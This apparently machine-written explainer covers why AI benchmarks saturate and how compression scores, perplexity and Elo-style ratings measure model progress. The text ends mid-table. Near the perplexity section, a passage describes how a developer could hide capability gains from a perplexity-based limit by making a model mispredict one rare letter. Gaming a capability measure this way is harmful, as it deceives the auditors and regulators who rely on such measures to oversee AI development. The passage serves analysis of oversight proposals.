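# Measuring AI progress when benchmarks saturate: compression scores, Elo ratings and saturation detection

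## Why scores on fixed tests stop rising

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking the answers. Researchers test many models on the same tasks and report each model's pass rate, the share of tasks it gets right, usually as a percentage. Pass rates on a few well-known benchmarks have long been the field's record of progress, but one after another they have stopped being much use for this. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score so near the top that further improvement barely raises their scores, and the scores can no longer be used to tell those models apart.

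Scores on fixed tests were levelling off before chatbots. Top models passed the human score on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, within a year, and roughly matched people on its harder successor about a year after its release, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). On ImageNet, a test of image recognition, the best accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose 0.1 percentage points the next year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023). *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks using a saturation index that rises as the gaps between top scores shrink relative to the estimated noise. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be.

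### What goes into a score

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is everything after that, including reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Developers can run a benchmark on either the base model or the post-trained one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the base version of GPT-4 a score of 86.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The choice of version may have mattered little at the time, since the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of human exams.

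A model's training text is so large that it may contain the test itself. This is called contamination, and because the model can then answer from memory, it pushes the score towards the maximum without a matching gain in ability. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks, were in GPT-4's training data, and left that benchmark out of its results.

Then there is sampling error, the part of a score that comes from the luck of which questions the test happens to include. Anthropic's Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

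$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

and a 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 questions, so a score of 90% carries a margin of about 4.6 points each way. With MMLU's 14,079 test questions the margin is half a point. These margins are too small when questions come in groups. On DROP, where many questions share one passage of text, Miller found the correct standard error to be three times the simple one. In the other direction, comparing two models question by question cancels some of the noise, because models tend to find the same questions hard. Chance also enters through the model's own answers, which vary from run to run: *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such statistics, notes that one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the published gap between two models.

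### The curve behind the plateau

Sampling error blurs a score at any level. The flattening near the top has a different cause, which is arithmetic. Suppose that a model has an ability $\theta$ and a task has a difficulty $b$, both on one scale. A standard assumption, borrowed from educational testing, is that the chance of passing follows a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

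When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. One more unit of ability raises that chance to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%. Each unit therefore adds less to the score than the one before, with gains of 23 points, then 15, then 7, and a fourth unit would add 3.

On real multiple-choice tests, the curve has a higher floor and a lower ceiling. With four options, blind guessing earns 25%, and a model that knows the right answer loses the mark when the answer key is wrong. The right-hand column below assumes four options and wrong keys on 6.5% of the questions, which is roughly the case for MMLU.

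| Ability minus difficulty | Pass rate, plain curve | Pass rate with guessing and wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 33% |
| −1 | 27% | 43% |
| 0 | 50% | 59% |
| 1 | 73% | 75% |
| 2 | 88% | 85% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% |
| 4 | 98% | 92% |

A real benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, which stretches the curve out, but it still flattens at both ends.

A larger test can help distinguish models near the top of the scale up to a point, but it can't correct errors in the answer key. On a plain logistic curve of score against ability, the slope at score $p$ is $p(1-p)$, while the sampling error is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The sampling error therefore shrinks more slowly than the slope near the top, and distinguishing two models a given small distance apart in ability takes more than five times as many questions at 95% as at 50%.

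### MMLU, 2020 to 2025

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) illustrates a benchmark's full period of use, because developers reported scores on it for years and then stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues collected questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Untrained online workers scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 89.8%, and they thought the test was likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

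The first MMLU results illustrate the floor. Three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing, so the test could not distinguish between them even though the largest was nearly five times the size of the smallest. The full-size GPT-3 reached 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model with extra training on question answering, did better at 48.9%, though people often remember GPT-3 as the top scorer.

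Scores then rose steeply, to 70.0% with GPT-3.5 and 86.4% with GPT-4 in 2023. After that the gains shrank. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* (April 2025) lists GPT-4.1 at 90.2%, GPT-4.5 at 90.8% and the reasoning model o1 at 91.8%.

The same table suggests that the models themselves had not become nearly equal. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 led GPT-4.1 by 9.4 points (75.7% against 66.3%), compared with 1.6 points on MMLU.

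Scores on MMLU had little room left to rise because some of its questions were faulty. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports a review by 14 experts of 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. Some questions were unclear, some had no correct option or more than one, and some had the wrong answer marked as correct. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty. Across the whole test, the estimate was 6.49%, which puts the practical ceiling near 93%. The faults also affect rankings. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model ranked 16th on the full virology sample but tied for first when the faulty questions were removed.

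A score of 93% is a soft ceiling, and anything above it would be a reason for suspicion. Lee's claim that a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating is a little too strong, because a model can match a faulty key by luck or because it read the key in training. Gema and colleagues found two subjects, professional law and formal logic, where models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which they took as possible evidence of memorisation.

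Sampling error alone does not support Lee's suggestion that the differences between 88% and 93% could be random noise. If the questions are treated as independent, the margin of error on a difference between two models near 90% is about 0.7 of a point, and o1's lead over GPT-4.1 is more than twice that. Prompt wording and uncertainty about the ceiling are bigger problems. Changes in the wording of the prompt shift MMLU scores by around 4% to 5%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Near the ceiling, the difference in ability that a score gap represents depends on exactly where the ceiling is. By the formula behind the table, o1's 1.6-point lead corresponds to about 0.4 units of ability if the ceiling is 95% and about 0.9 units if it is 93%, and nobody knows the error rate well enough to say which ceiling is right.

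By August 2026, the leading developers had stopped reporting MMLU scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found none for the four frontier models it surveyed, which included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Agarwal and Jain point out that a developer may drop a test because of cost or marketing, so a missing score does not prove saturation. Their comparison comes close to proving it, however. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% on MMLU, level with OpenAI's best of early 2025 and within about three points of the practical ceiling, so a much stronger model could barely outscore it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, Sarvam-105B scored 11.2% with tools, against 64.7% for Claude Opus 5.

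### Why harder tests do not join up

The usual response to saturation is a harder test, which separates models again for a while. MMLU-Pro, from 2024, offers ten answer options instead of MMLU's four, which lowers the score expected from guessing to 10%. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. Stanford HAI reports that by early 2026, the top 15 models all scored between 87% and just over 91% on MMLU-Pro.

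The replacement tests now saturate quickly too. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing company, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September 2026 because it was saturated. When Humanity's Last Exam opened in early 2025, the best score was 13.4%. By late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page listed it as a legacy evaluation, alongside MMLU-Pro, and a successor called HLE-Diamond had replaced it. In November, the top three models on the company's new robotics test scored 79, 78 and 75, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that staff were already adding harder tasks.

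Each new test starts its own scale. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional work in November 2026 on which the best model scores 12%. That model is obviously not weaker than GPT-3, which scored 43.9% on a different test, but the two percentages don't show how far apart the models are. Connecting the scales requires models that were tested on both and scored on the steep part of the curve in both. Few models qualify, because old models score near the bottom of the new test and new models score near the top of the old one, if their developers run it at all. Agarwal and Jain warn that even scores on different releases of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, are not directly comparable.

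Scores sometimes stop rising because the marking is faulty, so a plateau doesn't always mean that the old tasks are exhausted and need replacing. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, partly to exclude impossible tasks. A model solves a problem if its fix passes a set of automatic tests. The top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems, ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about one in six across the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions.

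Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, attributes much of benchmark saturation to pass/fail marking. After re-scoring released runs from eight benchmarks, Hu found that neighbouring top-ten systems on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the top ten tie if a pass means beating the median human, but their contest scores still separate them. Hu proposes keeping the tasks and giving graded credit. That looks right for tasks where the result is a quantity, such as contests or making a program run faster, but it offers less for questions with one correct answer.

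### Scales without a top mark

Three other kinds of measure avoid the fixed maximum. A compression score measures how well a model predicts text, usually as log loss, the average negative log probability it assigns to what actually comes next. A comparison rating, such as an Elo rating, is based on many judgements between two models' answers, so a stronger model can always rate higher than the current leader. A pooled scale gives each model a single ability score, fitted jointly to results from many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on it, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162, according to *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee.

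A scale with no upper limit can still saturate. A scale discriminates if it separates the best models by more than the uncertainty in their scores, which depends on the data behind it rather than on whether its units have a maximum. MMLU had a maximum in 2023 and still discriminated well between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, produces ratings with no maximum, but in early 2026 its top 15 models lay within about 46 points of each other, many with overlapping confidence intervals.

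The clearest example is the time horizon published by METR, a research group in Berkeley, California. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. A time horizon has no upper limit, but the hardest of METR's tasks took people about 30 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 began solving some of the hardest tasks in early 2026, it failed too few tasks for METR to estimate its time horizon precisely, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Timothy Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

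## What a compression score measures and guarantees

A compression score needs only text that the model has not seen, without tasks, an answer key or judges. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and researchers record the one for "chocolate". They repeat this across the text and average the negative logarithms of the recorded probabilities to get the log loss. Lower is better, and a model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1 would score zero.

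Researchers usually measure the base model, because post-training rewards good answers rather than accurate prediction of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the result as the ability of raw pretrained models to compress the information in text. This is literal compression, since any language model can be used to compress files, and its log loss gives the compressed file's size almost exactly.

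### Turning a predictor into a compressor

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in 1948 how short a coded message can be. The best code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a message of probability $p$, so likelier messages get shorter codes. Shannon was already building simple predictors of English from counts of how often letters follow one another, as *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) recounts.

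Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, gets very close to Shannon's ideal length with any predictor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible next tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the share of the token that actually comes next, then divides that share in the same way using the model's next prediction. After the last token, it writes down a short binary number that identifies the final interval.

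Suppose that a text has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The position of each share depends on the order in which the encoder lists the vocabulary, but one possible run looks like this:

| Token | Probability | Interval kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| First | 1/2 | 0 to 32/64 | 1/2 |
| Second | 1/4 | 16/64 to 24/64 | 1/8 |
| Third | 1/8 | 21/64 to 22/64 | 1/64 |

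The binary fraction 0.010101 equals 21/64, and every binary fraction that begins with these six digits lies inside the last interval, so the six bits identify the text. The tokens take 1, 2 and 3 bits, the negative base-2 logarithms of their probabilities. To decompress the text, a program with the same model finds the token whose share contains 21/64, outputs it, gets the model's probabilities for the next token and repeats.

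Real probabilities rarely match binary fractions exactly. The mismatch adds at most 2 bits to the whole text, however long it is, according to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026).

Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.9% of their original size, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary compression program gzip. The model's training data probably included some of this text, since Wikipedia is a standard source. Memorisation is a harder explanation to support for the results on other kinds of data. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4%, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

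These figures leave out the size of the model, even though decompressing the file requires the model. With the model included, the Llama 2 package is about 14 times the size of the original text. A compression score used to track AI progress also ignores the model's size, so a large model could score well by storing the text unless researchers keep that text out of its training data.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats "compressor" and "predictor" as equivalent when proposing that AI developers share such a measure. A predictor can be turned into a compressor, but the reverse requires a condition that Mazor and colleagues identified: the compressor must be monotone, meaning that the compressed files sort into the same order as the originals. Feeding random bits to such a compressor's decompressor produces a text with an $\ell$-bit code with probability at least $2^{-\ell}$.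 The outputs therefore form a predictive model whose total loss on any text is at most the text's compressed size. Because the compressor preserves order, the probability of each next token is quick to compute.

Without that condition, a compressor can be perfect while every practical predictor does badly, provided that one-way functions exist (calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse, on which cryptography depends). For example, a file might list the products of pairs of huge prime numbers, each followed by its two primes. A compressor can store only the primes and multiply them to recover the products. A model that predicts the file from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. A good file compressor therefore need not be a good predictor, but this doesn't affect scores computed from language models.

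### Perplexity and bits per byte

Encoding the three-token text took 6 bits, an average log loss of 2 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of this average, which here is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Developers often use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and raise $e$ to the power of the loss. The log loss is then 1.39 nats per token, but the perplexity is still 4. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the log loss.

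Both figures depend on how the model splits text into tokens. Suppose another model splits the same text into six tokens and also needs 6 bits for all of it. Its loss is 1 bit per token and its perplexity is 2, half the first model's, although the two models predicted the text equally well.

Bits per byte removes this effect by dividing the total cost by the length of the text, which is the same for every model:

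$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total bits}}{\text{bytes}} = \text{bits per token} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}$$

If the text is 12 bytes long, both models score 0.5 bits per byte. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* also gives a formula for converting one model's perplexity to the other's tokenization. The formula raises the perplexity to the power $n_B/n_A$, where $n_B$ is the model's own token count and $n_A$ is the other's. In the example, $2^{6/3} = 4$, so the apparent advantage disappears.

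In practice, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Even one developer's figures may not be consistent over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI's published series may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

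Bits per byte only puts scores in the same unit. For a fair comparison, two models must still predict the same text, because some data is harder to predict. Llama 2 7B needed about 0.7 bits per byte for Wikipedia but 1.8 for recorded speech. Scores also depend on how much preceding text is available to the model. Delétang and colleagues tested the models on separate chunks of 2,048 bytes, so the models could not use text from earlier chunks.

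### The floor under the loss

A compression score has no maximum set by its designers, but it does have a limit. Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, and this part of the loss never goes away. The standard decomposition is

$$\underbrace{H(D, M)}_{\text{log loss}} = \underbrace{H(D)}_{\text{entropy of the text}} + \underbrace{KL(D \,\|\, M)}_{\text{the model's excess}}$$

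where $D$ is the true distribution of the text and $M$ is the model's. The entropy is the average cost under the true probabilities, while the excess, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra cost of using the model's probabilities instead. It is never negative, and reaches zero only when the two distributions match.

A record of fair coin tosses shows both parts of the loss. Its entropy is 1 bit per toss. A model that always gives heads a probability of 3/4 has a loss of 0.42 bits on each head and 2 bits on each tail, or 1.21 bits on average. Training can remove the excess 0.21 bits, but no model, however intelligent, can get the average loss below 1 bit.

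Nobody knows the entropy of English. *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling*, an article in The Gradient, explains that Shannon defined it as a limit over ever longer blocks of text, so people can only estimate it from a finite sample. Any predictor's average loss over enough text gives an upper bound, because a real model achieved it, but there is no general way to compute a lower bound. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of the digits of π from a very distant starting point. They look like noise, but a short program produces all of them, so their true information content per digit is zero. Ordinary text could likewise contain regularities that no one has found.

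Liu collected entropy estimates going back to a 1951 experiment in which Shannon showed people part of a text and had them guess the next character until they got it right. Shannon used the number of guesses to calculate a range for the entropy, but Liu notes that the lower end depends on assumptions that do not always hold.

| Method | Bits per character | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People guess the next character (1951) | 0.6 to 1.3 | Range |
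| People bet on the next character (1978) | 1.3 | Upper bound |
| Compression with ever larger codebooks (2002) | 0.5 to 0.9 | Extrapolation |
| Best known compression of a Wikipedia file (January 2024) | 0.86 | Upper bound |
| Floor fitted to the losses of many language models (2022) | 0.54 | Extrapolation |

These numbers are only roughly comparable because the texts differ. For example, Shannon's text used 26 letters and a space, while the Wikipedia file is full of markup and timestamps.

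The unknown floor makes late gains hard to interpret. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.64 to 0.62 bits per character, a drop of about 3%. If the floor is 0.54, the loss above the floor has fallen from 0.10 to 0.08, so the model has removed a fifth of its remaining error. If the floor is 0.40, the same gain removes only a twelfth. MMLU's uncertain ceiling makes gains at high pass rates hard to interpret in the same way. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki names the unknown floor as one of the difficulties with using perplexity to set limits on AI development.

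### How loss falls with computing power

Developers have found that loss falls along a regular curve as they train larger models on more text. A scaling law describes the curve as a floor plus a falling power of the computation used in training, $C$:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

Liu takes the constants from DeepMind's 2022 study of the Chinchilla models: a floor $L_\infty$ of 1.69 nats per token, with $a = 1070$ and $b = 0.154$ when $C$ counts arithmetic operations. The formula then gives these values:

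| Training operations | Excess (nats per token) | Total loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{23}$ | 0.31 | 2.00 |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.22 | 1.91 |
| $10^{25}$ | 0.15 | 1.84 |
| $10^{26}$ | 0.11 | 1.80 |
| $10^{27}$ | 0.07 | 1.76 |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30% of the excess, which is the model's own error, so halving the excess takes about 90 times as much computation. Developers can measure only the total loss, which falls by 5% with the first tenfold increase and by less than 2% with the last. A chart of the total therefore seems to level off even while the excess keeps shrinking at the same rate.

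The scaling law was fitted to one family of models, and its floor is an extrapolation given without error bars. Better training methods can reach a given loss with less computation, which shifts the whole curve. The fitted floor of 1.69 may also be higher than the entropy of the text, because the fit cannot account for patterns that this kind of model never learns. Within one family, developers can still use the curve to predict a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones.

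### Why prediction might require intelligence

If all 27 of Shannon's symbols were equally likely, encoding each character would take 4.75 bits. People reduced this to around 1 bit by using what they knew about spelling, grammar and the subject to guess the text. Models reduce the number of bits in the same way. Spelling is enough to finish a half-written word, but a model has to do a calculation to predict its last line with confidence.

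In 1999, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney used this to argue for text compression as a test of AI. If a model assigned the true probability to every possible human conversation, it could answer a question by picking each reply with the probability that a person would give it, and its answers would be indistinguishable from a person's. It would therefore pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by their written answers.

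Liu describes a version that also applies to imperfect models. An ideal judge, who knows both the human and the machine probabilities, reads a stream of text and stops when the odds reach 10 to 1. The number of tokens needed is roughly

$$T \approx \frac{\ln 10}{L - L_\infty}$$

with the loss in nats. Halving the excess doubles the length of text that the model can produce before the judge identifies it. Liu puts GPT-4's excess at 0.14 nats per token, using the 2022 law and an estimate of its training computation, which gives the ideal judge an answer after about 16 tokens. From the results of an online guessing game, Liu estimates that real people need 5 to 14 times as long. This gives the excess a concrete meaning, but the meaning is resemblance to human writing. A perfect predictor of what people write would reproduce their mistakes at the rate people make them.

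On the other hand, predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Whoever compiled the file of prime numbers only had to multiply, but a model would have to factor to predict it well. A scientist can report an experiment's result by reading it off an instrument, but a model has to understand the experiment to predict the result. Better prediction could therefore require more than human ability.

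A more formal argument comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s defined an ideal predictor that combines every possible prediction program and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$. Over a text of any length, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of any chosen program by at most that program's length in bits. The predictor cannot run on a real computer, but it links good prediction to short descriptions. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) notes that it is also one of the two main ingredients of AIXI, a theoretical model of a superintelligent agent.

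Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI and is one of Delétang's co-authors, put the idea into practice with the Hutter Prize. It pays people for compressing the same billion-byte Wikipedia file more tightly than the previous record. The decompression program, including any neural network, counts towards the total size, so entrants gain nothing by hiding the text in the program. This rule also rewards short descriptions, in line with Solomonoff's theory. In early 2024 the winning entry shrank the file by a factor of 8.88.

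The size rule also makes the prize a poor guide to modern AI. In Delétang and colleagues' tests, a Transformer (the standard design for language models) with only 3.2 million parameters compressed the file to 17.7% of its size, counting the model. Llama 2 predicted the text far better but would lose to gzip under the prize's rules, because storing the model takes more bytes than it can save on a billion-byte file. The prize measures how much a small program can learn about one file. Log loss on unseen text comes closer to measuring how well a large model's learning carries over, which is what people want to know.

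### What a low loss leaves open

Every bit counts equally in the log loss, but people care about very few of them. Suppose a model's log loss on a 10,000-token report averages 2 bits per token, or 20,000 bits in total, and the report's conclusion is a single yes or no. If the model had no idea of the answer, the conclusion would account for 1 of those bits. Working the answer out in advance would remove that bit, reducing the total by 0.005%. Predicting the report's punctuation slightly better could easily reduce it by more.

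No theorem connects a particular loss to a particular skill either. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's loss chart. A comment on the forum post *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* says that perplexity is only a stand-in, unlike an Elo rating in a game, which measures what the player is trying to do. Loss often tracks benchmark scores closely in the models people have built, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

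*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can fail at a task while its perplexity is almost perfect. The task is to copy a string of 0s and 1s. The proof assumes a decoder-only Transformer, the usual kind of language model, with "compact" position embeddings. Most current ways of encoding token order meet this condition. The model always outputs its most probable symbol, and its probabilities never reach zero.

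Suppose such a model can copy every prefix of an infinite string, always giving the correct bit a probability above one half by a fixed margin. An earlier theorem on these Transformers shows that changing a small enough fraction of the input barely changes the output probabilities, and one bit of a long enough string is a small enough fraction. If we flip one bit, the model still reproduces the original string, so it gets the flipped bit wrong. This mistake adds a limited amount to the total loss, so its effect on the average loss per bit approaches zero as the string gets longer. If the model gives 0.999 to every correct bit and 0.001 to the flipped one, its average loss on a million bits is 0.001007 nats, compared with 0.001001 for the original string.

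Veličković and colleagues observed the same pattern in a small Transformer trained to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They acknowledge that this result comes mostly from averaging over many tokens rather than from the logarithm. The share of bits copied correctly would hide the mistake just as well, but the total loss in bits would not, because the missed bit always adds at least 1. They prove that a good average conceals a failure on some long inputs, but not that the model with the lower loss on a broad collection of text is usually worse.

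Their other argument does concern the logarithm. Take a yes-or-no task on which a model has accuracy $a$ and always gives its chosen answer a probability of $1-\gamma$. Its log loss is

$$-a\ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma$$

A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence has a loss of 0.61. One that is right 80% of the time but states 99% confidence has a loss of 0.93, because each confident mistake adds so much to the loss. Choosing by perplexity would therefore select the less accurate model, and the overconfident one would need an accuracy of about 87% to match its loss. An underconfident model can also improve its perplexity while becoming less accurate. For example, a model with 90% accuracy and 60% confidence would have a better perplexity if its confidence rose to 80% and its accuracy fell to 77%.

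To find out how often this happens, the researchers trained a Transformer to say whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and tested versions saved throughout training. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, lower loss went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so versions with lower loss tended to be less accurate, and the most accurate version had one of the highest losses. This is one artificial task, chosen because Transformers have difficulty generalizing it to longer strings. Still, the result is a reason to trust loss less on material unlike the training text, where people most want to know what a new model can do.

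A high loss is even weaker evidence of inability. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. The model could still prove theorems or write software.

A less obvious version would give Z a probability of one in a billion, so each Z would take about 30 bits to encode. At the letter's usual frequency in English, this would add around 0.02 bits per character, which is more than the 2022 scaling law predicts a model would gain from increasing training from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ operations. A developer that wanted its model to look weaker could therefore hide the benefit of a tenfold increase in computation by making the model predict one rare letter badly. Larsen and colleagues conclude that any limit based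 on perplexity would depend on the developers' good faith or on auditors able to inspect the training methods and data.

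## What an Elo-style rating measures and guarantees

A comparison rating needs only pairs of answers and someone to pick the better one in each pair, so it works without an answer key or a model's probabilities. Turning those choices into one number per model requires an assumption. In the Bradley–Terry model, every competitor has a single strength, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths.

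### From taste tests to chess

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. Bradley was working on taste tests, where flavour has no natural unit and tasters judge most easily when they compare a few samples at a time. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, retraces the derivation. With only two products, each comparison is like tossing a biased coin: the first product wins with probability $\pi_1$ and the second with probability $\pi_2$, and the two add up to 1. Bradley and Terry extended this to any number of products by giving each one a positive "worth" $\pi$ and assuming that

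$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

A product with a worth of 3 therefore beats one with a worth of 1 three times out of four. The assumption greatly reduces the number of values to estimate from the data. A hundred competitors form 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own win probability, but the model describes them all with 100 worths.

Bradley calls the extension heuristic, but *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many stronger arguments for it. One, from 1955, starts from the rule that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Giving each competitor one strength and requiring this rule to hold for every trio leads to the Bradley–Terry formula.

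The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already applied the formula to chess tournaments in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929). According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the researchers who revived the idea in the 1950s did not cite this work and may not have known of it.

Bradley and Terry advised comparing the logarithms of the worths, which lie on a linear scale, as *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* recounts. In logarithms, the formula becomes the logistic curve that described pass rates, with an opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty. (Indices that pool many benchmarks use the same mathematics, with tasks as the opponents.) The Elo scale, named after the physicist and chess organiser Arpad Elo, only changes the units:

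$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

| Rating lead | Expected score of the stronger side |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

*The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978) uses a slightly different curve for its main table, assuming that a player's performances follow a bell curve around an average. That curve gives 92% for a 400-point lead. Chess players already grouped themselves into classes 200 points wide, and a one-class lead gives odds of 3.17 to 1 on the bell curve. That is very close to the square root of 10, so a two-class lead gives odds of almost exactly 10 to 1 on the logistic curve.

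### One game at a time, or all at once

Chess federations update ratings as results come in, using the rule

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K(S - E)$$

where $S$ is the actual score (1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss), $E$ is the expected score, and $K$ sets the size of the step. Suppose that A is rated 1300, B is rated 1200 and $K$ is 32. A's expected score is 0.64, so a win earns A $32 \times 0.36$, or 11.5 points, and B loses the same number. If B wins, 20.5 points go the other way. A draw costs A 4.5 points.

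*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the Elo update rule applies gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, to the log loss. Each game moves the ratings a small step towards better predictions of who wins.

The final ratings depend on the order of the games. If two competitors start level and win one game each, whoever won the second game finishes about 3 points ahead. This is reasonable for chess players, because their skill changes and recent games are better evidence of their current skill. Elo describes values of $K$ from 10 to 32, and higher values give recent games more weight. A language model with fixed weights does not improve between comparisons, so later results should not count more than earlier ones.

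The alternative is a maximum-likelihood fit, which uses all the games at once and finds the strengths that make the whole record most probable. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, the probability to maximise is

$$\prod_{i,j}\left(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}\right)^{w_{ij}}$$

At the maximum, every competitor's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j (w_{ij}+w_{ji})\,\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

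A computer solves these equations by starting from a guess and correcting it repeatedly. Zermelo devised the standard procedure. In *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, Newman (2022) rearranged it to run over a hundred times faster in some cases.

Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, called A to D here:

| Result | Actual wins | Wins expected from the fit |
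|---|---|---|
| B over A | 112 of 140 | 115.9 |
| C over A | 39 of 54 | 36.7 |
| D over A | 34 of 57 | 32.5 |
| B over C | 46 of 63 | 43.7 |
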